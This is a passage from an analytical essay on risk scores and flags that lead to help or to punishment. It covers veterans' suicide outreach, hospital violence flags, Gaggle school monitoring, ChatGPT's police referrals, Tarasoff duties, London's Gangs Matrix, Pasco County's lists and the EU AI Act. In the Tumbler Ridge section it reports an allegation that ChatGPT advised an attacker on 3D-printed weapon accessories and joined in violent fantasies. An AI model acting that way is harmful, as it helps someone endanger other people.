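It is still unclear whether the calls save lives. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed patients for up to two years and found no effect on suicide or on deaths overall. They estimated that suicides fell by 8% over two years, with a range from a 32% fall to a 24% rise. They calculated that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% change within a year. The programme may therefore prevent some deaths, or it may prevent only attempts that people would have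 survived. Dent and colleagues note that people who die by suicide tend to be older, are more often men and use more lethal methods than people who survive an attempt, and the outreach may not work as well for them.

The Markup's *VA Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm to Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024) reported that the model gave White men priority for calls and ignored sexual violence during military service, which affects a far larger share of women. If White men die by suicide more often, a model trained on deaths will favour them even when it works as intended. But since the VA uses the score to offer help, the more worrying error is failing to call a woman who needs it. The VA introduced a new version in 2025 that adds military sexual trauma and violence by a partner as risk factors and no longer uses race or ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag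 Suicide Risk* (2025).

### Violence flags on hospital records

Hospital staff often mark a patient's record to warn colleagues that the patient may become violent. They add these behavioural flags after a screening questionnaire or an incident, or on their own judgement. The case for flags is that patients sometimes injure nurses, and the next shift should know what happened on the last one.

Suppose Ruth once hit a nurse while confused after an anaesthetic, and somebody flagged her record. At her next emergency visit, staff could give her a quiet room, a nurse she knows and early pain relief. They could also call security, tie her to the bed or lock her in a room alone. A frightened patient may well struggle when guards surround her. If she does, her record will contain a second incident that seems to confirm the flag.

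These flags are rare but unevenly spread. *Prevalence of Behavioral Flags in the Electronic Health Record* (Agarwal, Seeburger and colleagues, 2023) covered 195,691 emergency patients, of whom 683 had a flag. The rate was 4.0 per 1,000 for Black patients and 2.4 for White patients. These rates alone don't prove bias, because they don't show how the patients had behaved.

*Behavioral Health Flag Use by Race and Ethnicity*, a study in a children's emergency department, found that staff flagged Black youths for high aggression risk more often than White youths even when their recorded answers to the screening questions were similar. The problem arose in how staff went from score to flag, so improving the questionnaire would not fix it. The study covered one hospital and could not rule out that staff had other clinical reasons.

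*Inequities in the Application of Behavioral Flags for Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* (Edwell, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 55,865 hospital encounters and also found more flags for Black children, particularly those under eight. Young children are rarely a serious danger to staff, and Edwell and colleagues suggest that staff may be reacting to the family. If so, the flag in the child's record is really about an argument between adults, and nurses who treat the child years later may not know that.

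### Prescriber, pharmacist, ward staff and software

The same warning leads to different responses partly because the people who receive it know different things and have different options.

| Decider | What they have to go on | Supportive response | Coercive response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriber | The score, the medical history and the patient | Naloxone, addiction treatment, a review of the case | Refusing or stopping the medicine |
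| Pharmacist | The score and the prescriptions, often without the diagnosis | Naloxone, a call to the prescriber | Declining to fill the prescription |
| Ward staff | A flag and the patient's behaviour now | A quiet room, time, pain relief | Security, restraint, seclusion |
| Software default | Whatever the designers built in | A task to contact the patient | A warning with no task attached |

The pharmacist may be in the worst position to judge whether a prescription is worth the risk. Even if Ruth's doctor has decided that her painkillers are, a pharmacist who sees only the score and a list of drugs can undo that decision, as McElfresh and colleagues warn. Pain News Network's *Are Rx Drug Databases ‘Trojan Horses’ for Law Enforcement?* describes pharmacists as under enormous pressure to watch for suspicious patients and doctors. Phoning the doctor would often settle the matter, but it takes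 longer than refusing to fill the prescription.

Ward staff have the least time, and they have a reason to be cautious that prescribers don't, because the nurse reading the flag may be the person at risk of injury.

A risk tool's design can push the people who use it toward protecting patients or toward punishing them. NarxCare shows its scores to a doctor who is deciding whether to prescribe, but it puts its list of nearby addiction treatment providers in a drop-down menu, so a busy doctor can refuse the prescription without opening the list. REACH VET gives a named coordinator a list of patients to follow up, and the VA tracks whether anyone has tried to contact them.

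## Flagged messages: schools and chatbot companies

Jay, the older brother of seven-year-old Mia, is 15. Late one Sunday he types, "I can't do tomorrow. They'll all be sorry." He may be thinking of killing himself or of hurting someone at school, or he may just be dreading a class presentation. If he writes it on a school laptop, monitoring software may alert his school. If he writes it to ChatGPT, OpenAI's systems may flag it. What happens next will depend largely on whether he seems likely to hurt himself or someone else.

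This kind of software analyzes a person's words, whereas the VA's suicide model uses a person's records. It usually relies on a classifier, a program that scores each piece of text by how closely it resembles examples that people have labelled as, say, threats or self-harm. The software flags text that scores above a cut-off. The score measures how alarming the words look, not how likely their author is to hurt anyone.

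### From a school laptop to a counsellor

About 1,500 American school districts, with roughly six million students, use a product called Gaggle. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, describes how it works. An algorithm scans what students write or search for on school devices at any hour, and on their own devices when they log in to a school account. It sends a screenshot of anything worrying to Gaggle's staff, who alert the school if they think the matter may be serious. If the danger looks imminent, the staff phone school officials. In rare cases, when nobody answers, they may ask the police to check on the student. If Jay's writing were flagged as an imminent danger on a Sunday night, a police officer could be sent instead of a counsellor because no school official answered the phone.

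Otherwise, school staff decide how to respond. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told the reporters that three or four alerts came in each month and that the district contacted parents immediately in about half the cases.

The table combines figures from that investigation with figures from a later Associated Press report, *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025).

| District | Period | Gaggle alerts | What happened or what they concerned |
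|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver, Washington | One year | Nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of enrolment | At one arts school, about 1 student in 4 |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | One school year | Close to 1,000 | 281 for suicide, 168 for harassment |
| Lawrence, Kansas | Ten months | Over 1,200 | Staff judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues |
| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases |

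More than 200 of the false alarms in Lawrence came from homework. Gaggle's reviewers are supposed to screen out such cases before they reach a school, so the high rate of false alarms suggests that the reviewers forward anything doubtful. That may be reasonable if the worst result is an unneeded chat with a counsellor. A counsellor at a Vancouver high school welcomed minor alerts as a chance to meet students.

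Schools and companies say the software saves lives. Officials in Lawrence credit it with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In another Washington district, a student who may have been trafficked wrote messages knowing that a staff member would read them. A former superintendent described this as a way of asking for help.

These are plausible accounts, but school officials told Bryan and Lurye that they don't track how well the technology works. A 2023 RAND study found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote it, pointed out that more alerts won't prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors to act on them. Vancouver's three-year contract cost $328,036, about as much as employing one more counsellor.

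Even the mildest response can hurt a student. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family, and the board dropped Gaggle in 2023. In Owasso, a student called Zoe stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. The Vancouver counsellor said students find workarounds once they know the software is flagging them. The software may therefore miss students who have something to hide and discourage others from asking ordinary questions.

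### When a school alert reaches the police

In August 2023, a 13-year-old in Tennessee joked about killing Mexicans after friends teased her about her tan. She wrote the joke in a chat linked to her school email, and Gaggle flagged it. Police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. A court later confined her to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation.

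A law that Tennessee passed that year requires any threat of mass violence against a school to go straight to the police, which leaves school staff little room to decide that a child was joking. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had been "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". But Gaggle does not control what a school or state does with its alerts.

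In Polk County, the 72 hospitalisation cases came under the Baker Act, a Florida law that lets authorities require a mental health examination of someone who may be a danger to themselves or others. That is about one case for every seven alerts. The rate across all alerts may be lower, because the figures come from the district's school safety programme, which may have seen only the more serious ones. Some of the 72 children may have been in immediate danger. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, said that many children remember such examinations as traumatic rather than helpful.

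The two investigations describe individual arrests but give no district's total, so nobody can say from them how often an alert ends in handcuffs.

### Two routes inside ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) distinguishes users who may harm themselves from users who may harm others. If Jay seems suicidal, ChatGPT should respond with sympathy and point him to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States. If he seems to be planning to hurt someone else, the system sends the conversation to a small team of reviewers, who can ban him and may tell the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At that time OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy.

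The company gave more detail in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag accounts or conversations. Trained staff then read the flagged text in context, along with any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for deeper investigation using structured criteria.

| | School laptop with Gaggle | ChatGPT, if Jay seems suicidal | ChatGPT, if Jay seems a threat to others |
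|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the message | Gaggle's reviewers, then school staff | Reviewers in some cases involving teenagers | OpenAI's reviewers |
| Supportive responses | A counsellor | A crisis line, encouragement to talk to someone he trusts | De-escalation by ChatGPT |
| Others who may hear of it | His parents, the police | His parents, if he has linked his account to theirs | The police |
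| What OpenAI or the school can impose | School discipline | Added limits on what ChatGPT will tell him | A ban |

OpenAI responds supportively to people at risk and coercively to those who pose a risk to others. This is a sensible default, since sending an armed officer to someone in a suicidal crisis can make it worse. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) draws the opposite lesson from the case of a woman who killed herself after talking to ChatGPT, noting that a human therapist would have had to report the danger she was in.

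The division works less well for people who belong on both sides. One was a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida who began confiding in ChatGPT in March 2026 after a break-up. According to 박's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026), he wrote that he would kill his former girlfriend and then himself. OpenAI told the FBI. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office in May. Officers checked on the woman and found that he had been harassing her by phone and on social media. He later pleaded guilty to three felonies and received eight years' probation, with no prison term and no formal conviction.

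This case best supports police referral because the threat named a victim who could independently confirm the harassment. The user told ChatGPT that he owned guns, but his lawyer said he did not, so reviewers who read only the chat would have misjudged one part of the danger.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Ali's *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

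OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers had considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They did not find the "credible and imminent planning" required for a referral. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered a second account that the attacker had used.

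The ban did not protect anyone in Tumbler Ridge. It closed one account of a person the company considered dangerous enough to exclude, but it did not lead to help for that person or a warning to anyone else.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under its current criteria, which no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. She also wrote that the company had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that some of the changes came before the shooting. If so, OpenAI might have identified the account by reviewing those it had already banned.

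British Columbia gives a different account of what went wrong. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province filed a lawsuit in California in September, alleging that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. No court has tested the claim. If it is true, the software and the reviewers did their jobs, and the failure was in the leaders' final decision.

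The chats would help settle this, but OpenAI refused to give them to the province. It is also challenging an order from the provincial privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). In late November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described a new allegation that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories and had joined in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. If true, that would be a more serious failure than silence, because ChatGPT itself would have helped someone the company should have been worried about.

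### What companies and lawmakers have changed

After the shooting, OpenAI promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the cut-offs in its automated systems. It also introduced safety summaries, which give ChatGPT relevant context from earlier conversations so it can detect danger that builds up slowly. OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 52% in tests involving harm to others and by 39% in tests involving suicide and self-harm. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. A mistake about Jay could affect how ChatGPT responds to him later.

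In October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that it may pause the account if this happens repeatedly, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Teenagers will also get less practical information about weapons, even if nothing suggests that they mean harm. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account for violating its rules on violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that the company is still working on a similar alert for paused accounts.

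The alert could do more for Jay than a ban alone, since it brings in an adult who can ask him what he meant. Ending the chat is riskier. It stops ChatGPT from feeding a violent fantasy, but it cuts off someone who may have been talking to nobody else.

Other companies also go to the police. Snapchat's software flagged a teenage girl's joke about school shootings in a private story, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours, her lawyer told Lurye. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic reported two conversations with its chatbot, Claude, to the police within six weeks. In one, a user allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa, a commentator on chatbot failures, criticises Anthropic for not publishing a threshold for such reports.

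Lawmakers have moved more slowly than the companies. In September, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code, which only the federal Parliament can amend, to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

### Whether a therapist's duty applies to a company

People who think OpenAI should have called the police often have in mind a duty that American courts first imposed on therapists. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he was rational and let him go. Nobody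 warned Tarasoff or her family, and two months later Poddar killed her.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, California's Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that therapists could have a duty to warn a patient's intended victim. It reheard the case and in 1976 replaced this with a broader duty to protect. If a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, this could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. Many American states now have a version of this duty, though some only permit therapists to warn.

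The ruling rests on the special relationship between therapist and patient. American law does not ordinarily require people to protect a stranger from someone else's violence, even if they can see it coming. The same court found that the campus police, who had held Poddar and released him, had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no such relationship with her or Poddar. OpenAI can argue that it is closer to the police than to a therapist, because it does not treat its users and has hundreds of millions of them.

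The argument is weaker once a reviewer has read the conversation. A company takes on part of a clinician's job when it scans for threats, employs people to judge them and consults mental health experts about hard cases. Courts sometimes hold people responsible for carelessly doing something they had no duty to take on. British Columbia also alleges that OpenAI told the public its protections worked.

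The duty also requires an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the California court refused to extend it to a young offender's general threat to kill an unnamed child in the neighbourhood. The Florida analyst's threats would easily meet this requirement, but the Tumbler Ridge chats might not if the attacker never identified a victim or a school. OpenAI's current referral criteria are broader than *Tarasoff* on this point, since a user need not mention a target.

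Even if the legal duty applied to chatbot companies, they could not fulfill it the way a therapist can. A therapist can see a patient again tomorrow, change the treatment, call a relative or arrange a hospital bed. OpenAI may not know who a user is and cannot examine anyone, so it has few options between suggesting a crisis line and calling the police. It is adding some, such as the alerts to parents and a trusted contact whom adult users can name in advance.

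A court may never decide these questions in the Tumbler Ridge cases. OpenAI has asked for dozens of claims by victims and families to be dismissed, arguing that the claims belong in British Columbia.

### Missed threats and needless visits

British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". A call could have prevented it, but the campus police spoke to Poddar in person and still let him go.

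Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack does 1,000 units of harm, a needless police visit does 1, and telling the police prevents one attack in ten. Reporting a real attacker then prevents 100 units of harm on average, or 99 after subtracting 1 for the visit, so a company following the usual cut-off rule should call the police whenever the risk is above 1%. This is a strong argument for calling early, and a standard of "credible and imminent planning" probably requires a much higher risk.

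But a needless visit can do far more harm than an awkward conversation. If such visits often lead to a strip search or weeks in custody, their average harm might be 20, which would raise the cut-off to 20%.

The difference between these two cut-offs matters because attacks are so rare. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot and ten of them will attack someone this year. Excellent software flags nine of the ten, along with one in every 100,000 of the others, or about 1,000 harmless people. Reviewers then clear 95% of the harmless people without clearing any of the attackers. Of the 59 people who remain, nine are attackers, or about 15%. Unless the company can better distinguish the attackers from the harmless people, it should report all 59 if the police respond gently and none of them if the police respond harshly.

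A company can't control how police respond to a referral, especially abroad. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans with ChatGPT to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. Authorities there held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. He denies guilt. The referral may have saved the boy's life, or the farmer may have been detained because his messages were misread.

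His lawyer also objects that investigators received only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Police in the Florida case likewise got one side of the conversation. An officer who reads only one side can't tell whether a violent sentence is part of a story the chatbot suggested or a real plan it encouraged.

Chatbot companies now have a reason to report too many users, just as a doctor who fears losing his licence has a reason to refuse a prescription. A company that fails to report a future attacker can face dozens of lawsuits. But a harmless user visited by the police may never learn why, and if he does, few other people will hear about it.

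### The numbers that would allow a judgment

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It has hundreds of millions of users, so that is at most about one referral per million users. The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and links to two news reports as evidence, one of them about the Brazilian farmer. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not give an earlier figure for comparison, name the countries involved, or report how many referrals led to arrests or charges.

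OpenAI publishes more about requests from governments than about its own reports to police. Its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* shows that it received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026, but not how many times the company itself approached the police about violence.

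The company has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, without committing itself to particular figures. These would be the most useful:

| Figure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Conversations flagged, and the share that reviewers dismissed, banned or referred | How high the cut-off for calling the police really is |
| Time from the first alarming message to the referral | Whether the police could have acted in time |
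| What police found and did after each referral | How many visits were needless, and how much harm they did |
| Known attackers who had used the chatbot | How many threats the software, the reviewers or the managers missed |

The third row depends on the police telling the company what happened, which they may be unwilling or legally unable to do. The other rows require only the company's own files and public reports of attacks.

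School districts could publish the equivalent more easily, because staff usually know what happened to a student. They would need to count visits to a counsellor, calls to parents, police contacts, arrests and involuntary examinations separately, and report how many alerts staff considered false. A large district could also introduce the software in randomly chosen schools first and compare hospital visits for self-harm between those schools and the rest. School shootings are too rare for such a trial to show whether monitoring prevents them.

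## Legal limits on turning a score for help into grounds for sanction

Ray, the hypothetical man with several gun arrests, has a 9% chance of shooting someone in the next year. Few people would object if his city offered him a job because of that number, but many would object if it punished him, since he hasn't shot anyone.

*Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) connects this objection to retributivism, the theory that people deserve punishment only for wrongs they have committed, and in proportion to them. Being at risk of breaking the law isn't a wrong, so on this view Ray keeps the right to decide his own future unless he breaks the law.

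Apart from what Ray deserves, another argument against penalizing him for his score is that he can't avoid the penalty. People can usually avoid a penalty by obeying the law, but his score rests on arrests that have already happened and perhaps on what his friends did. An offer of help, by contrast, doesn't blame him for anything, and he can turn it down.

### The case for restraining high-risk people

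Utilitarians judge a policy by its consequences, so they ask whether the crimes it prevents outweigh the harm to people it restrains needlessly. Suppose the city detained 100 men like Ray for a year and so prevented nine shootings. At $2.3 million per gunshot injury, the figure used in the Chicago victim study, preventing those shootings would be worth $20.7 million, or $207,000 per man detained. Detention would pass the test if it cost less than that, counting both the jail's expenses and the year each man lost, including the 91 who would not have shot anyone.

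The sum leaves out less burdensome ways of preventing the same shootings and how a year in jail affects a man's later behaviour. But a utilitarian can include both and may still favour detaining some people.

A defender of restraint can also argue that it isn't punishment. Health officials may quarantine someone with a dangerous infection who has done nothing wrong. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the US Supreme Court used similar reasoning to uphold the detention of dangerous defendants before trial. But the defendants had to be charged with a serious crime, and a judge had to find, after a hearing and on clear and convincing evidence, that no conditions of release would keep others safe. Police lists rarely come with such safeguards. If restraint is like quarantine, the city should have to try gentler measures first, review each case regularly and show strong evidence of danger, which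 a 9% score does not provide.

The harder cases involve a real offence. Greene and colleagues note that Pennsylvania requires judges to consider a defendant's future dangerousness at sentencing. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected a defendant's claim that a COMPAS score in his pre-sentence report had violated his right to an individual sentence. Defenders of such rules can say that the penalty is for the crime and the prediction only helps a judge choose within the lawful range. But if Daniel gets a harsher charge than his neighbour for the same fight, the prediction is the only reason for the difference.

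The prediction may also depend on which tool the court uses. Greene and colleagues describe a defendant in Iowa whom one instrument rated at high risk of another sexual offence and a second rated average. That disagreement is tolerable when a programme is offering him treatment. A judge would find it much harder to justify adding a year to his sentence because of the first rating.

### Purpose limitation in Europe and the UK

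Purpose limitation is the legal rule that restricts an organisation from reusing data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the new purpose has to be compatible with the original one. To judge compatibility, the organisation considers how closely the two purposes are linked, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect the person.

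Suppose a youth centre wants to arrange counselling for Daniel and records that he was shot. Telling the counsellor is plainly compatible with that purpose, but telling police officers who are deciding whom to stop probably isn't.

Police can still get the record by other means, because the GDPR lets national law override purpose limitation where this is necessary and proportionate for preventing crime. Once they hold it, a separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive, applies. It allows police to reuse data for another policing purpose if the law authorises this and the new use is necessary and proportionate. It also requires them to distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects, convicted offenders, victims and others such as witnesses. For a risk list, this duty may matter more than purpose limitation, since an officer reading Tom's entry should be able to see that he is listed because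 people tried to kill him.

The UK kept versions of both laws after leaving the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then loosened purpose limitation by listing some new uses that automatically count as compatible if they are necessary. The list includes preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people, so either response to a high score could qualify.

### Sector by sector in the United States

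The United States has no general law of this kind. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal agencies but has broad exceptions for sharing, and its limits on sharing do not apply to city police or county sheriffs. Other laws protect particular kinds of records. Hospitals and insurers must follow HIPAA, the health privacy law, but it has several exceptions for police. Schools must follow FERPA, the education privacy law, but they may treat a police officer who works in the school as a school official and let the officer see student records for that job.

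The strictest federal rules cover the records of addiction treatment programmes. Nobody may use these records to bring charges against a patient without her consent or a special court order.

How well the law protects a fact about Ruth therefore depends on who recorded it. If a specialist clinic treats her for opioid addiction, a prosecutor can't simply use its file against her. Police in some states can obtain records of her painkiller prescriptions much more easily. If an officer writes in a report that she seemed addicted, hardly any federal privacy rules stop a sheriff from using that remark to calculate a risk score.

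### Keeping help and enforcement apart

Agencies can also build the separation into their own systems.

| Measure | What it is meant to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | Keep police from searching a support programme's records | Someone emails a copy |
| Access limits | Show the score only to people who need it | Managers give everyone a login |
| Ban on onward sharing | Stop a recipient from passing the data on | Nobody tells the recipient |
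| Deletion date | Stop an old flag from affecting a new decision | Staff keep informal copies |
| Log of who looked and why | Let a supervisor trace misuse | Nobody reads it |

Allegheny County applies several of these limits to Hello Baby. It does not keep the program's scores or show them to child welfare staff. Chicago had few such limits, and its scores reached prosecutors.

All five measures are meant to keep information from the wrong people, so they do little once it has leaked. A ban on using the information against the person would still help Daniel after a leak. If a prosecutor learned that he had been on a list for a job programme, she could not mention it or let it affect the charge. The addiction treatment rules already work roughly this way.

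Separating help from punishment can keep urgent warnings from being shared. If Ray tells an outreach worker that he is going to shoot someone tonight, the worker must be able to warn somebody. Reviews of child deaths in England have often found that several agencies each knew part of what was happening and didn't tell the others. An exception for specific, serious threats deals with much of this problem, because the worker can pass on what Ray said without handing over his score or his file.

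### London's Gangs Violence Matrix

In 2012, London's Metropolitan Police began keeping the Gangs Violence Matrix, a list of alleged gang members. Each of the 32 boroughs had its own version, according to SCL's *Met Police’s use of gang member intelligence gathering database breaches DPA 1998* (2018). Entries included a person's home address and whether police considered him a prolific firearms offender or a knife carrier. Police rated each person red, amber or green, with green for the lowest risk.

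After complaints from Amnesty International, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, investigated the list. It accepted that the Met had a valid reason to keep one but found serious breaches in how officers used it. In November 2018 the ICO ordered changes, including clearly distinguishing victims of crime from offenders, which the Matrix did not always do. A housing official who received a list without that distinction could have taken Tom for a gang member.

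The regulator also found that the Met had shared too much data with other organisations, according to IAPP's *ICO finds MPS use of Gangs Matrix violates data protection laws*. ITPro's *ICO says Metropolitan Police breached data protection laws with Gangs Matrix* reports that the Met had never assessed the Matrix's effects on data protection and now had to encrypt the list. The Met also had to erase informal lists of people who no longer met the criteria for inclusion. Black people made up 78% of those on the Matrix.

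The Met replied that the Matrix, a single list, helped it both target violent offenders and prevent people from becoming victims, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with Gangs Matrix enforcement notice* and an earlier report by the same outlet.

The sharing may have put people in danger in the borough of Newham. In 2017 a council employee emailed an unredacted version with details of 203 people to 44 recipients, and rival gang members later obtained photographs of it. Some of the people listed became victims of violence that year, though the ICO could not say whether the leak was the cause. The ICO fined the council £145,000 in 2019.

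The Met removed 374 people from the Matrix, and the ICO accepted that the Met had complied with the order. But many low-risk people stayed on the list until the human rights group Liberty helped bring a legal challenge. In a November 2022 settlement, the Met accepted that it had operated the Matrix unlawfully, in breach of the right to private and family life, and agreed to remove more than 1,000 people it had rated low-risk. In 2024 it replaced the Matrix with the Violence Harm Assessment.

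### Pasco County's lists

As part of what it called intelligence-led policing, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept a list of "prolific offenders" and another of schoolchildren it considered at risk of turning to crime. It built the second list from its own files, school records, and child welfare records of abuse and neglect.

According to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program*, one D in a semester or three or four absences in a quarter was enough to mark a student "at risk", and being the victim of a personal crime also counted. Under such criteria, if child welfare staff confirmed that Carla had neglected Jay, the record of that neglect could help put him on a sheriff's list of possible future criminals.

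The sheriff's office denied that it was predicting crimes. In a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2021), it said that both programmes were "focused on serving our community".

People on the prolific offender list and their families had a different experience. Deputies flagged Darlene Deegan's son, who was addicted to opioids, and for three years they kept coming to her house to ask where he was. She also received $3,000 in fines for petty code violations, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024). The *Complaint* (2021) that the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, filed for Deegan and three other residents quotes a former deputy who said the policy was to make people's lives "miserable until they move or sue".

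The judge dismissed the residents' equal protection claim, partly because people on the list were not a group that the Constitution specially protects, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*. He also found that the sheriff's written policies were not unconstitutional on their face, but left for trial how deputies had applied them to these families.

The parties settled in December 2024 before that trial. The Institute for Justice's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) records that deputies' visits, some at night, went beyond the ordinary permission anyone has to knock on a door and interfered with family relationships and personal liberty. The four residents received $105,000, and the sheriff promised not to bring back the prolific offender programme or anything substantially similar. In *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), the residents' law firm describes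 the settlement as an admission of repeated constitutional violations, but the agreement also states that the sheriff denies liability.

The settlement does not mention grades, child welfare records or the list of schoolchildren. The US Justice Department reached a separate agreement with the school district over its treatment of disabled students, including referrals to police. That agreement does not directly address the sheriff's programme, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *P.A.S.C.O. Coalition Responds to Settlement Agreement*. So neither agreement resolves whether a sheriff may use a child's history of abuse to predict whether that child will commit crimes.

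The two cases show what a general data protection law adds. In London, a regulator could order changes to the list itself, including for people who did not know they were on it. In Pasco, four residents won mainly because of what deputies did at their homes. Outsiders also had trouble finding out how the programme worked. Southern Legal Counsel, which sued for the programme's records, reports that a Florida appeal court ruled the sheriff had broken public records law by withholding them.

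### Victims and offenders in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats predicting that someone will commit a crime differently from predicting that someone will suffer one. It bans AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a criminal offence based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing someone's data to evaluate or predict things about them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban rests on the principle that authorities should judge people on their actual behaviour. This principle is close to the retributivist argument about Ray.

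Under a large exception to the ban, police may use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Such tools are legal but count as high-risk, so their makers and users have duties such as keeping logs and arranging human oversight. The ban also doesn't cover predictions about places or administrative offences. It would not cover a score like Mia's, because that score predicts removal from home, which is not a crime.

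Police tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime are high-risk too. The European Commission gives the example of a system that estimates the danger to someone facing domestic violence. A coercive response to that score, such as a restraining order, would normally apply to the partner, whom the system may not have scored.

The Commission reads the exception for offenders broadly. In one of its examples, police score detained young suspects for their risk of reoffending, and the Commission treats the detention as enough to supply the verifiable facts the exception requires. But police decide whom to detain, so a wrongly detained teenager could lose the ban's protection because of a police mistake. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation in May, so readings like this one may change.

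Scores used in prisons and probation generally remain legal as well. The Future of Privacy Forum describes OxRec, a tool for predicting reoffending that the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year. After an investigation found that the tool had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, the justice ministry told the service to fix it or stop using it.

The EU postponed many of the high-risk rules in 2026. The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The dates below come from the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), except the start date for penalties, which comes from Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

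| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting offending solely from profiling or personality | 2 February 2025, with penalties from 2 August 2025 |
| Main high-risk duties for police tools that predict victims or offenders | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| The same duties for public authorities' older tools whose design has not changed significantly | 2 August 2030 |

A European police force that starts using a victim score today may therefore run it until 2030 without meeting the main high-risk duties, if it doesn't redesign the tool. Data protection law still applies.

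### A score that predicts both

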